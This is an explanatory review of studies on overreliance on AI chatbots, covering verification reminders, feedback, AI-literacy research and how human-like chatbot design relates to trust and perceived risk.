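Rules like these can also go out of date. The researchers and members of the public wrote them between November 2023 and May 2024, based on what ChatGPT could do then, and it can now search for sources. If an LLM becomes good at interpreting blood tests, a rule against asking about them will cause underreliance. How quickly a rule goes out of date depends partly on the reason behind it. "It often gets this wrong" may stop being true with the next model, but "it doesn't know your medical history" stays true until the user supplies that history.

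Better models do not automatically make the risky questions safe, either. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews a study that gave members of the public medical scenarios. People helped by an LLM identified the relevant condition less often than the LLM did alone, and no more often than people using their ordinary resources. Some of the error arises in the conversation, so testing the model by itself would miss it.

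### A reminder attached to the advice

People may forget a lesson by the time they need it, so another approach is to remind them to check while they are reading an answer. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (December 2024) tested such a reminder, as well as the coloured highlighting and the advice without a final answer. GPT-4o's advice ended with one sentence reminding people to "verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem" because the model might not know the full context.

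Besides the law school questions, participants estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a jar. They guessed, saw the AI's estimate, and could then revise their guess. In this task, moving more than halfway towards the AI's number counts as accepting the advice, and advice counts as good if it would have improved the guess.

| | Law: right advice accepted | Law: wrong advice accepted | Law: discrimination | Jar: good advice accepted | Jar: bad advice accepted | Jar: discrimination |
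|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% | 10 points | 80% | 61% | 19 points |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 27 points | 74% | 53% | 21 points |
| Highlighting | 52% | 38% | 14 points | 80% | 58% | 22 points |
| No final answer | 58% | 37% | 21 points | 45% | 45% | 0 points |

On the law questions, the reminder was the only change that reduced overreliance without increasing underreliance. At those rates, the number of correct answers in the invented example would rise from about 71 to 74 out of 100. People spent about as long on advice with the reminder as on plain advice, but much longer on advice that left out the final answer. In the jar task, where leaving out the answer meant people had to do the last step of the calculation themselves, they used good and bad advice equally often.

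People also rated their confidence before and after seeing the advice. Across all groups, confidence in the law answers rose more when people had wrongly followed or wrongly ignored the advice than when they had made the right choice. The reminder partly corrected this, since people who followed wrong advice gained less confidence than people who followed right advice (*p* = 0.04). With highlighting, confidence still rose more after wrong choices, and people rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful. In the jar task, only the group without a final answer gained more confidence from right choices than from wrong ones.

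The evidence for the reminder's success is limited. The *p*-value for its effect on the ratio of right to wrong advice accepted was 0.04, but this was one of 36 comparisons of reliance, and the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons. The published *p*-values also appear to come from one-sided tests, because they are 0.5 where two groups had the same rate. A two-sided test would give about 0.08. Each person answered only two law questions, and a rough calculation from the published rates suggests that the true gain in discrimination could be between slightly below zero and nearly 40 points. In the jar task, the gain was only two points.

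It is also odd that a reminder to verify would help when the researchers had asked participants not to consult other sources. If the reminder worked, it probably made them reread the argument, which can help with a logic question because everything they need is on the page. Rereading is much less useful when the answer is a drug dose or a date.

In an earlier study, *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, some of the same researchers (Bo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) tested a similar reminder with 199 computer science students in Canada. The students used a tutor based on GPT-4 and were randomly assigned to see its replies with or without reminders to check them. On one difficult question, the tutor was often misleading, and students' marks fell after they used it, by an average of 0.05 out of 1 with the reminders and 0.14 without them (*p* = 0.06). Students could have protected their marks on this question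 by ignoring all of the tutor's advice, so the result can't distinguish better judgment from general suspicion. Students who saw the reminders also wrote slightly longer messages to the tutor, averaging 26 words instead of 22, which may mean they were thinking harder about what to ask.

### Later tests of warnings

Later tests of warnings have been less encouraging. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak and colleagues gave 186 medical students three cases, each with two plausible diagnoses. After choosing one, students read feedback attributed to ChatGPT that argued for the other. Half also saw a prominent version of the familiar notice, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." According to Blanchard and colleagues, the notice did not change how students used the advice.

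This trial was not an exact repeat of the law school experiment. Its cases were deliberately ambiguous, so it could measure whether students became more or less willing to change their minds, but not whether they became better at knowing when to. The wording also differed. The law school reminder gave people a reason for doubt and told them to adapt the advice to their own problem, while the notice under ChatGPT's answers mostly repeats what people already know.

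The public seems to know that generative AI makes mistakes. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 Americans in May 2025, and 70% said it does so at least sometimes. About three quarters of those who answered a question about checking said they check its output at least some of the time, though people may well report more checking than they do. When participants marked up sample messages, they tended to dislike general warnings about mistakes and to prefer guidance on checking results. People are more likely to read a message they find useful, but this preference doesn't show that such guidance works.

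A reminder that works at first may stop working. Hospital staff who hear too many false alarms learn to ignore them, and *To Rely or Not to Rely?* raises the same worry about a sentence that appears under every answer. Someone who uses a chatbot daily could see it thousands of times a year, mostly under answers that are fine. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) reports that disclaimers had little effect, but it had only 52 participants, relied on their own ratings of trust and did not check whether they had read the disclaimers.

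Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the methods they reviewed. Descriptions of where a particular AI tends to fail look more promising. In one study from the review, such descriptions helped people detect errors and rely on AI more appropriately in three areas. For example, a user who learned that an AI often miscounts people in crowded photos would have reason to check those answers and not the rest. The source links in Kim and colleagues' trivia experiment were similarly specific.

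### Finding out which answers were wrong

The French pupils could see how their prompts turned out. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of such feedback. Participants answered reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an LLM, which argued for an answer the researchers had assigned. In the first four conversations, the LLM always argued for the right answer with some participants and never did with others. The researchers then measured how often it persuaded people in the fifth.

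| LLM's record in the first four conversations | Persuaded, with feedback | Persuaded, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

People who saw the correct answer after each conversation quickly learned whether to trust the LLM. Without this feedback, an LLM that had been wrong every time was at least as persuasive as one that had been right every time. Colombatto and colleagues' participants also got no feedback, and they did not think ChatGPT was less intelligent after it gave wrong advice. Using a chatbot every day is therefore not the same as practising with feedback, because no one points out most of the chatbot's mistakes.

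The feedback taught people how far to trust the LLM as a whole, but they showed little ability to tell its true arguments from its false ones. True arguments were more persuasive only when people had started out very confident in their own answer. In signal detection terms, feedback moved people's threshold for accepting the LLM's arguments to match its reliability, without clearly improving that ability. This is valuable when an AI is nearly always right or nearly always wrong, but real chatbots are usually good at some tasks and bad at others. If Ana learned that a chatbot is right 80% of the time, she still wouldn't know which 20 of its 100 answers to doubt.

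Feedback might do more if people received it separately for each kind of task. Someone who found that a chatbot got 19 of 20 summaries right but made up 8 of 20 references would have learned from experience a rule much like those in the Australian animation. Lessons are a good place for this because a teacher can choose questions with known answers.

The effect of a lesson also depends on what people practise. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), American adults took an interactive lesson in which they played an LLM going through its training. Afterwards they reported knowing more about AI than a comparison group did. But trust in AI fell by about the same amount in both groups, from 5.13 to 4.70 after the interactive lesson and from 4.91 to 4.54 in the comparison group, possibly because both sets of materials discussed AI's limitations. Acting out how a model learns may be a memorable way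 to understand the process, but it gives people no practice in judging the model's answers.

Even people with long training can be misled by AI errors. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial in which 44 physicians, who had all completed a 20-hour AI literacy course, diagnosed invented patients with optional help from ChatGPT. Physicians given advice with planted errors scored significantly lower than those given error-free advice. Since every physician had taken the course, the trial can't show how much it helped.

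### What seems to help

Task-specific rules are the most promising of these methods for a message to the general public. They produced the clearest selective caution, in a randomised trial whose participants had less education than most people in this research. The materials took less than four minutes. The rules are also the only one of these methods that tells people what they can safely ask, which should limit underreliance. But nobody has yet shown that the Australian materials change what people ask ChatGPT at home, or that people who follow the rules accept fewer wrong answers.

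Practice with feedback probably teaches more, since people have to use what they have learned and can see when they are wrong. It takes time and somebody to organise it, so it suits schools and workplaces better than a public campaign. A general reminder takes almost no effort but has given inconsistent results, and the encouraging results come from GPT-4 and GPT-4o in 2024. A reminder that named the likely error, such as an invented reference, and appeared only when that error was likely would give people a specific rule when they need it, but the system would have to detect when its answers are likely to be wrong.

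All of these methods work without changing whether people think a chatbot has a mind. The Australian rules are mostly about missing information and would apply equally well to advice from a knowledgeable stranger on the phone. This is another reason to doubt that people must stop seeing AI as human-like before they can use it sensibly.

None of the three main studies measured fear of AI. Clerc and colleagues asked pupils about their attitudes to AI and their trust in it before and after the workshop, and found no clear change on any single measure. Ayre and colleagues asked about trust, and participants in the law school experiment rated the advice's accuracy and helpfulness. The closest measure came from the Canadian classroom, where students tended to agree that they feared negative consequences from using LLMs for coursework. But the researchers asked this only at the start, before any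 student had seen a reminder.

The effect on fear could go either way. In Kelley and colleagues' survey, people who were very or extremely concerned about generative AI had about one quarter the odds of trusting its results compared with unconcerned people, after adjusting for factors such as how much they used it. If distrust increases concern, a lesson that lowers trust, as the animation did, could make people more worried about AI in general. But people who know which questions are safe to ask may feel more in control and worry less. Ayre and colleagues could have found out by adding a few questions about specific harms to their survey, which took about nine minutes.

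## Why people who know less about AI can be both keener on it and more afraid

*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) found that people who knew less about AI were generally keener to use it. One of its studies also measured fear, and people who knew less were more afraid of AI. The researchers think they were keener because AI seems magical to people who don't understand it. If that sense of magic also makes people more afraid, explaining how AI works might reduce both the keenness and the fear.

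Most people expect those who know more about AI to want to use it more. In four polls that Tully and colleagues ran, between 64% and 74% of respondents predicted this. All 36 executives they asked at a European insurance company said they would aim new AI products at customers who know more about AI.

### Testing knowledge and willingness

Longoni explains in The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call* (2025) that earlier measures often confused what people know about AI with what they think they know. She and her colleagues therefore used two multiple-choice tests. They wrote the first test's 25 questions themselves. Claude and ChatGPT drafted the second test, which has one question for each of 17 skills listed in an earlier paper on AI literacy. One question asks how supervised machine learning algorithms learn. The options are from labelled data (the right answer), from rewards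 and punishments, by observing human behaviour, and from intrinsic motivation.

Some questions in the longer test have little to do with AI, including one about a security standard for card payments. A bigger problem is a question in the shorter test about where AI typically excels, where "pattern recognition" is scored as right and "creativity" as wrong. Someone who thinks AI is creative loses a mark, and the same belief could make her keener to have AI write a story. This overlap can't explain the whole result, because Tully and colleagues found a similar link when they used only the technical questions.

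They measured willingness, which they call receptivity, in several ways. The correlations in the table are calculated from the published test statistics, and a negative value means people who knew less were keener.

| Who took part | Measure of willingness | Correlation with knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 27 countries | Agreement with four favourable statements about AI | −0.60 |
| 234 undergraduates | Using AI for four writing assignments | −0.23 |
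| 401 online workers | Reported use of five kinds of AI tool | −0.28 |
| 1,006 US adults | Preferring AI to a human for five tasks | −0.32 |
| 1,000 online participants | Agreement with the same four statements | −0.07 |
| 1,099 online workers | Preferring AI to a human for 26 tasks | −0.19 |

The strongest correlation comes from comparing countries, but it is the least informative about individuals, because a country can have many AI engineers and a public that knows little about AI. Tully and colleagues compared a 2021 opinion survey with an index of AI talent based on measures such as job titles, programming activity and coursework. Agreement with the favourable statements was about 6 percentage points lower in a country with twice the talent score, or just under 4 points lower after adjusting for health, education and income.

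One of the four statements is that AI will "profoundly change my daily life" within three to five years. Someone can agree with that and dread the change, so the measure partly records how much people expect AI to matter.

### Keener but more afraid

The 1,000 online participants also rated how much they feared AI and how capable they thought it was. The fear questions were about whether AI will turn against humans, make them obsolete, take away their humanity or stop them connecting with each other. For capability, participants judged whether an algorithm could do tasks such as composing a song, driving a car and recommending a gift.

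On seven-point scales, someone who got 10 of the 17 knowledge questions right was on average about 0.2 points more willing to use AI than someone who got 15. The lower scorer was also about 0.45 points more afraid of AI, but rated it about 0.35 points less capable. These differences are modest, given that a gap of five questions is more than two standard deviations.

Tully and colleagues asked a different sample of 202 people how ethical it would be for AI to do each of 26 tasks, and lower scorers gave slightly lower ratings (*p* = 0.031). Another 203 people rated how capable AI was of doing the same tasks, and their ratings showed no clear link with knowledge. So the evidence that lower scorers doubt AI's abilities is mixed, and no single group of participants showed the full pattern.

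*Those Who Know Less About AI are More Likely to Adopt It*, a summary for marketers by the same researchers, says that knowledgeable consumers focus on AI's technical limitations and ethical problems. That fits poorly with the researchers' own data, in which higher scorers rated AI as more ethical than lower scorers did, and at least as capable.

These findings are averages, so the low scorers who were keen on AI may not have been the ones who were afraid of it, though the same person can be both.

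Fear may have held some low scorers back. When Tully and colleagues adjusted for fear and perceived capability, the link between low scores and willingness to use AI became stronger. Low scorers would probably have been even keener to use AI if they had been no more afraid of it than others and had thought it just as capable. An explanation that reassured them could therefore increase their use of AI, unless it also made AI less appealing for some other reason.

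### Magic and awe

Tully and colleagues think the other reason is that AI can seem magical. When AI writes a joke, someone who knows little about it may assume it has a sense of humour, and be amazed that a machine could have one. Someone who knows more can see how a program could produce jokes by finding patterns in text, so she feels less wonder and has less desire to use AI.

The researchers asked the 1,006 US adults how much they agreed with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry". They also asked the 1,000 online participants about awe, including whether thinking about AI gave them goosebumps. Lower scorers in both samples found AI more magical, and those in the online sample also felt more awe.

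The researchers used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the link between test scores and willingness perceived magic accounts for. They multiplied the change in perceived magic for each extra correct answer by the change in willingness for each extra point of perceived magic among people with the same test score. Among the US adults, willingness was 0.10 points lower for each extra correct answer, and perceived magic accounted for between 0.01 and 0.03 points of that difference. That is roughly a tenth to a third, so most of the link remains unexplained.

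In the online sample, the route through magic and then awe was about as large as the whole link, but that link was tiny. Mediation analysis also can't show what causes what. People may call AI magical because they already like it. And some well-informed people might agree that AI "seems to conjure answers out of thin air" because they have seen a chatbot invent a reference.

In one experiment, Tully and colleagues tried to make AI seem more or less magical. They asked 1,032 US adults how likely they would be to use AI to write a song for a friend's birthday. Half read about the "enchanting and magical" world of AI music, and the other half read about its "practical and efficient" world. Average willingness differed by only 0.02 points on a seven-point scale between the two groups. The link between people's knowledge of AI and their willingness to use it was slightly weaker after the practical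 description, but that difference could easily be chance (*p* = 0.38).

The researchers treat this as directional support for their theory. It is better evidence that a few enchanting adjectives don't make people keener on AI, which fits the earlier experiments on wording. The researchers do not report checking whether the descriptions changed how magical AI seemed to people, so a stronger treatment might still make them keener.

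Awe could plausibly cause fear, since people feel awe at things too vast for their existing understanding, and such things can be frightening. But none of this evidence shows that it does. In the interview with The Capitol Forum, Longoni speculates that companies selling AI with the wrong sort of allure might scare off customers who know little about it, but she says the team hasn't fully tested this. Tully and colleagues report how knowledge relates to awe and to fear, but not whether people who felt more awe were also more afraid. Their data are public, so someone could check whether they were.

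### Writing an editorial or checking its facts

If people are keener on AI because it seems magical, low scorers should be less keen on it for tasks that don't seem to require human qualities. Tully and colleagues tested this by randomly assigning 1,006 members of a consumer panel to judge one of two sets of ten tasks. The sets covered the same fields, but one contained tasks that people associate with human traits and the other contained more mechanical work.

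| Field | Human traits | More mechanical |
|---|---|---|
| News | Writing an opinionated editorial | Checking facts and sources |
| Cooking | Creating a dish that represents a culture | Scaling a recipe for 4–6 people up to 75–100 |
| Healthcare | End-of-life care and counselling | Analysing test results |

For tasks associated with human traits, preference for AI was 0.12 points lower for each extra correct answer on the knowledge test. For more mechanical tasks, it was 0.08 points higher, so people who knew more were keener on AI. In the sample that rated 26 tasks, the low scorers' extra enthusiasm was also smaller for tasks that seemed objective.

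The reversal fits the magic theory, but the researchers do not report measuring magic or awe in this experiment. A simpler explanation is that people who know more about AI are choosier about where to use it. Among people who scored one standard deviation above average, the preference for AI was about 1.7 points stronger for mechanical tasks than for human ones, compared with 0.6 points among those one standard deviation below. That looks like the selectivity a good lesson should produce, although nobody tested how well AI did any of these tasks.

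The reversal makes it harder to argue that knowledge reduces overreliance. Researchers have mostly measured overreliance with logic puzzles, trivia and estimates, which are more like checking facts than comforting the dying. People who knew more about AI were more likely to prefer it for that kind of task.

### Low scores and careless answers

Careless survey answers may explain part of the pattern. Someone who clicks through a survey without reading will do badly on a knowledge test, and her other answers will average near the middle of each scale. If most attentive people prefer a human for comforting the dying and AI for scaling a recipe, she will look unusually keen on AI for the first task and unusually reluctant to use it for the second. Tully and colleagues found this same reversal.

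*AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?* (Inouzhe Valdes, 2026) gives another reason for concern. It reanalysed the study of reported AI use, separating writing assistants such as ChatGPT from four less familiar kinds of tool, including image generators and meditation apps. People who scored one standard deviation higher on AI knowledge had about a third lower odds of having used one of the less familiar tools. For writing assistants, there was no clear link with knowledge after adjusting for age, income and other characteristics (*p* = 0.39). With the original study's adjustments there was a link, but it was weaker than for the other tools.

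Careless answers would produce a difference like this. Four of the five possible answers count as having used a tool, so somebody clicking at random would appear to have used each one 80% of the time. That is close to the real figure for writing assistants, which about two thirds of participants had used, but far above the figures for the other tools, which ranged from 22% to 35%. A few random clickers could therefore make low scorers appear to use the less common tools more than they do.

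Inattention can't be the whole explanation. Tully and colleagues screened participants with simple attention checks, and in the 26-task study they also removed people who admitted answering at random. Among the undergraduates, 42% failed an attention check, but the link remained significant without them. Still, correctly answering a sum such as 12 minus 4 at the start of a survey doesn't show that someone was still reading 20 minutes later. To the extent that low scores reflect inattention, teaching people about AI would not close the gap.

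The reanalysis is also relevant to overreliance because the link with knowledge was weakest for writing assistants, the tools most similar to the chatbots used in reliance experiments.

Willingness to use AI isn't the same as overreliance. None of Tully's participants had to accept or reject an AI's answer to a question, so the studies didn't measure how well people tell right answers from wrong ones. The study of undergraduates came closest. Its five options ran from not using AI to handing in its text unchanged, and the fourth was to fact-check the text before handing it in. But the researchers averaged these choices across four assignments, so a student who used AI text for everything and checked all of it would score higher than one who used AI only for ideas, even though the first student might make fewer mistakes.

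### Confidence among people who say they know AI

Being able to judge answers produced with AI matters more for overreliance than being keen on AI. *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 246 people in the United States. Participants solved 20 logic problems from a law school admission test and had to send GPT-4o at least one message about each. On average, they thought they had got 16.5 right, but they had got 13.0. That was slightly fewer than GPT-4o got by itself (13.7) but more than the 9.5 people got without AI in an earlier study.

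Afterwards they rated their own knowledge of AI on 31 statements covering technical understanding, critical appraisal and practical use. People who rated their technical understanding higher overestimated their scores more (a correlation of 0.21), but they did not get more answers right. Based on the published figures, someone one standard deviation above average in self-rated technical understanding overestimated by roughly 0.8 questions more than someone at the average. The correlation was almost the same (0.20) among 245 new participants whom the researchers had promised a bonus for accurate estimates. Self-rated critical appraisal and practical use had weaker links with overestimation.

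Participants also rated their confidence after each problem. If you picked one of a person's right answers and one of their wrong answers at random, they would have been more confident in the right one about 62% of the time. Someone who couldn't tell them apart would score 50%. In the second study, people who claimed more technical understanding did worse on this measure (a correlation of −0.21). The correlation in the first study was also negative, but it was only −0.10 and could be chance. These results come closer to measuring discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, than anything in Tully's research, and they provide no evidence that technical knowledge helps.

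However, the participants rated their own knowledge of AI, and nobody tested it. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* correctly refers to users who "considered themselves more AI literate", but it also quotes Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, as saying that higher AI literacy "brings more overconfidence". People who rate themselves generously will tend to overrate both their knowledge of AI and their score on a logic test, even if neither causes the other. Fernandes and colleagues could have checked this by asking the 207 people who worked without AI to rate their knowledge of it too, but they did not. Those people overestimated their scores by about 3.9 questions, almost exactly as much as the people who had used AI.

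Self-ratings and tests of AI knowledge often disagree. *How to Assess AI Literacy* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem. In the French workshop study, Clerc and colleagues found that pupils' ratings of their own knowledge and thinking habits predicted neither how they handled the chatbot nor their final scores. The Finnish-led study therefore doesn't contradict Tully's, because someone could test badly, claim to understand AI well, enjoy using it and trust the results too much.

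Given Fernandes's result, one risk of a public explanation is that readers will think they understand AI better than they do, as viewers of the video on next-word prediction may have.

### Teaching what the high scorers know

Tully and colleagues measured knowledge instead of teaching it because, they say, it is hard to change quickly. Longoni calls the work "purely descriptive". Tully and colleagues still warn that demystifying AI may reduce its appeal, which would follow only if knowledge itself causes the difference between high and low scorers.

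Among the online workers, high scorers also knew more history, biology, geography and literature (a correlation of 0.51), were more willing to adopt new technology and were more often men. The link between scores and AI use remained after the researchers adjusted for these differences, but they could not adjust for everything. For example, someone who has spent a year watching AI tools fail may have learned the facts in the test and also become reluctant to use the tools. Teaching a reader that supervised algorithms use labelled data would raise their test score without giving them that experience.

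Experiments that taught people about AI have not clearly reproduced the difference, and none of them measured awe. The Estonian text on ChatGPT made students reject more right answers. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, people who acted out a model's training scored higher on a literacy scale than the comparison group (55.2 versus 51.4), but trust in AI fell by about the same amount in both groups.

Suppose knowledge caused all the differences Tully and colleagues found among their 1,000 online participants, which is a generous assumption. A course that helped someone answer five more of the 17 questions would lower her fear by 0.45 points and her willingness to use AI by 0.2. Without a benchmark, nobody could say whether her fear had become more accurate. She would also think AI was more capable, which might make her more ready to accept its answers. Using AI a little less would help her only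 if she had been using it too much, since, as Longoni points out, people can be harmed by adopting AI too little as well as too much.

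## Human-like chatbots and perceived risk

Articles, videos and lessons change what people hear about AI, but designers can also change the chatbot itself by adding or removing a name, a face and a friendly manner. If human-likeness increases both trust and fear, a plainer chatbot should reduce both. But people usually see less risk in things they trust, so a human-like chatbot might make its users trust it more and worry less, and a plainer one would do the reverse.

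Earlier studies conflict on whether human-likeness is linked to more or less perceived risk. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (Reani, He and Bao, 2026) describes two of them. In one, people who found an LLM more human-like thought its information more accurate and saw less risk in it. In the other, a study of robots in banking, a very human-like appearance was associated with greater perceived risk.

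### A financial adviser called David

Reani and colleagues asked 1,256 people, more than 90% of them American, to get investment advice from a simulated chatbot. Prompts beside the chat suggested what to type, and the conversation ended with a specific recommendation. The researchers randomly varied the chatbot's picture (a photo of a person or a picture of a computer), its name (David or a code such as "bot#156"), and its writing style (friendly with small talk, or distant and procedural).

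Participants then used seven-point scales to rate, among other things, how human-like the adviser seemed, how much they trusted it and how risky it would be to follow its recommendation. The friendly style raised human-likeness ratings by 0.29 points and the photo by 0.20, while the name made no difference. Participants rated the version with all three features 0.57 points more human-like than the version with none.

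None of the features, alone or in combination, significantly changed trust. They could still have an effect, because they barely changed how human-like the adviser seemed. Based on how people's ratings were related, the friendly style should have raised trust by only about 0.1 points, and the study had a less than 50% chance of detecting a change that small. Reani and colleagues do not report whether the features changed perceived risk, which would have most directly tested whether human-like design makes advice seem safer.

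### Competence and comfort

The main analysis compares people who found the adviser more human-like with people who found it less so, regardless of which version they had used. It distinguishes cognitive trust, the belief that the adviser is competent and reliable, from affective trust, which is emotional comfort with the adviser and a sense that it is warm and means well. Someone can have either kind without the other, as when a patient trusts a brusque surgeon's skill but doesn't feel comfortable with them.

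In the proposed path, human-likeness affects perceived risk through trust. People who rated the adviser one point more human-like reported 0.218 points more cognitive trust in it. Among people whose other ratings were the same, each extra point of cognitive trust was associated with 0.359 points less perceived risk. Multiplying the two coefficients gives an indirect effect of −0.078. The table shows the same calculation for affective trust, using the published coefficients.

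| Path from human-likeness to perceived risk | Calculation | Perceived risk, per point of human-likeness |
|---|---|---|
| Through cognitive trust | 0.218 × −0.359 | −0.078 |
| Through affective trust | 0.401 × 0.105 | +0.042 |
| Not through either kind of trust | | +0.120 |
| Total | | +0.084 |

The total is positive, so people who found the adviser more human-like saw slightly more risk in its recommendation. The link is weak, since someone who gave the highest possible rating for human-likeness would on average see only about half a point more risk than someone who gave the lowest. Reani and colleagues write in their abstract that human-likeness indirectly lowers perceived risk through both kinds of trust, but their tables support this only for cognitive trust. People who felt more comfortable with the adviser saw slightly more risk, if anything, and that link disappeared in some versions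 of the analysis.

The results also varied with self-rated financial knowledge. The indirect effect of human-likeness on perceived risk through cognitive trust was −0.093 among people who rated their knowledge low. It was −0.060 among those who rated it high, because they were less inclined to see a human-like adviser as competent. The part of the link that doesn't run through trust was positive, at 0.042 for the low group, which could be chance, and 0.161 for the high group. All the paths together add up to roughly zero for the low group and about 0.13 for the high group. So people who rated their knowledge low did not see a human-like adviser's recommendation as safer overall, and those who rated it high saw it as riskier. Reani and colleagues suggest that experts may take a warm manner as a sign of salesmanship.

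### What an indirect effect can show

As with Tully and colleagues' findings on magic and awe, an indirect effect doesn't show what causes what. Reani and colleagues randomly assigned the adviser's features, but not how human-like it seemed to each person or how much each person trusted it. People gave all these ratings in one sitting after the conversation, so the causal order could be different. For example, someone who thought the recommended investment sounded safe might have concluded that the adviser was competent.

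Some people tend to choose high numbers on any scale. This habit could also produce a small positive link between human-likeness and perceived risk, even if neither affected the other. That would fit this study, where ratings of human-likeness, affective trust, financial knowledge and perceived risk all rose together.

Reani and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't establish a causal sequence. To test one, researchers would have to change trust directly, for instance by showing half the participants a good record of the adviser's past recommendations and the other half a poor one. If the first group perceived less risk, researchers could be more confident that trust lowers perceived risk.

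### Connection without trust

Other researchers have made chatbots more human-like and measured trust afterwards. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025), 2,400 people in six countries chatted with GPT-4o about everyday subjects such as food. The most human-like version had a name, used emojis, varied the speed of its replies and showed warmth. On a five-point scale, people rated it 0.39 points more human-like than the plainest version.

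Participants then played a game with real incentives, choosing how many of 100 points to entrust to the chatbot. The two groups entrusted almost exactly the same amount, and the sample was large enough to rule out all but small differences. Similarly, the companion video in the study by Chen and colleagues raised mind attribution without raising trust. The effect may vary by country. Brazilians reported more trust in the human-like chatbot, and Japanese participants reported less trust in one of the human-like versions, but each country had only about 100 people per version.

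One possible reason is that the human-like design did not make GPT-4o seem more competent or intelligent. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 2,000 conversations and reports that people who thought an LLM more competent trusted it more but did not find it more human-like. Warmth was associated with both trust and human-likeness. These links were stronger for personal subjects such as relationships, so a chat about food may understate the effect of warmth when somebody wants marriage advice.

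### Machine-like wording as reassurance

Removing human terms could also increase trust. *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* (Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger, 2026) reports two experiments from the University of Augsburg. In the first, 862 people in Germany read an article about a chatbot that had answered patients' questions better than doctors. The article emphasised either progress or risks, and described the chatbot as warm and empathetic, as precise and objective, or as neither.

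The table compares average trust with that of readers of the risk article that described the chatbot as neither. Differences are in points on a seven-point scale, calculated from the published coefficients.

| | Neither | Warm and empathetic | Precise and objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk article | 0 | +0.28 | +0.48 |
| Progress article | +0.43 | +0.31 | +0.43 |

Calling the chatbot precise and objective raised trust by about half a point among people who had read about risks, but did not raise it among people who had read about progress. The warm description had a smaller effect, which was not significant after correcting for multiple tests. Readers of the risk article may have wanted reassurance, which readers of the progress article already had.

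Silva Luna and colleagues link the effect to a common expectation that machines are systematic and accurate. "Precise and objective" is also praise, so the content changed as well as the wording. A mechanistic description without any claim of accuracy might not have the same effect. But the writer of a public explanation could easily include such praise without noticing, and readers might then check the chatbot's answers less.

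In the second experiment, 868 people first read an article about AI and labour shortages, again in either a progress or a risk version. They then chatted about brain–computer interfaces with either Kai, which had a human avatar and a warm style, or InfoBot, which had a picture of a chip and gave concise facts. People rated their personal connection with Kai about half a point higher than with InfoBot, but did not trust Kai more.

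This experiment also shows how an indirect effect, read alone, can lead a designer to expect a benefit that the overall comparison doesn't show. People felt more strongly that they were in someone's company when talking to Kai, and people who felt this trusted their chatbot more. Multiplying the strengths of those two links gives an indirect gain in trust of 0.26 points, with a margin of error that stays well above zero. Yet Kai's overall trust rating was no higher than InfoBot's. Either something else about Kai lowered trust as much as the sense of company raised it, or company and trust go together without one causing the other.

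The Augsburg experiments provide less evidence about fear. In the second experiment, people who had read the progress article were less afraid, and less fearful people trusted the chatbot more, but the implied gain in trust was only about 0.05 points. The researchers measured fear before the chat, so Kai and InfoBot could not have affected it. In the first experiment, they analysed fear as a response to the progress or risk framing, not to the description of the chatbot. They did not measure perceived risk in either experiment.

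### Ten answers to the same question

A product's design can also reveal how its LLM works. An LLM can give different answers to the same question, but a chatbot normally shows only one. *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity* (Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman, 2025) tested whether seeing several answers would make an LLM seem less human and help people judge how far to trust it.

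Nineteen people at a university, nearly all graduate students, each considered one question about the invention of the light bulb, the density of Jupiter, work–life balance or a logic puzzle. Each person saw three displays, in an order that varied between participants: one GPT-4 answer, ten answers, and another ten with similar sentences highlighted in matching colours. After each display, they rated how much they trusted the model and how human-like it seemed.

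The researchers found no significant effect on either. With only 19 participants, they could easily have missed a moderate effect, and the participants had little tendency to see machines as human to begin with.

Interviews suggest that people drew opposite conclusions from variation in the model's answers. One participant who saw conflicting answers to the logic puzzle called the output "word salad" and decided that the model had "no idea what it's talking about". Another participant rated the model "very lifelike" because its answers to the same puzzle varied. A third pointed out that a person asked for advice ten times would also say slightly different things. People who already know how LLMs work see variation as evidence of random choice, but others may see it as spontaneity.

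Trust also both rose and fell. Several people trusted the model more when its answers agreed, and one said that after always getting the same main answer they wouldn't even check Google. Seeing whether answers agree is more useful than a general warning because it gives people information about the particular question they asked.

But the answer most responses agree on can be wrong. The logic puzzle is to work out which of three girls has an elder brother. The answer is Clarissa, who has a brother and is the youngest in her family. In the set of ten answers that Swoopes and colleagues reproduce, eight begin by naming Keira, who is the oldest in her family, so anyone who went with the majority would have been wrong. The researchers do not report how often participants reached the right answer, so the study can't show whether seeing ten answers improved discrimination.

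### Less reliance or more worry

If human-likeness affects perceived risk only through cognitive trust, and that path is causal, making a chatbot less human-like would lower people's belief in its competence and make its advice seem riskier. They might accept fewer wrong answers, but they would also worry more, whereas a single public explanation is supposed to reduce both overreliance and inflated fear.

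The effect would be tiny, at least for the features Reani and colleagues tested. Replacing the fully human-like David with the fully machine-like bot would raise perceived risk by about 0.05 points out of seven, even among people with little financial knowledge. If the overall link were causal instead, the same change would make the advice seem slightly less risky. Neither estimate shows what people would do, because nobody in the study had to decide whether to invest.

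Greater worry about a product can also be justified. Someone may be right to hesitate before investing her savings as a chatbot suggests, and the study provides no benchmark for the investment's real risk.

### From one adviser to society

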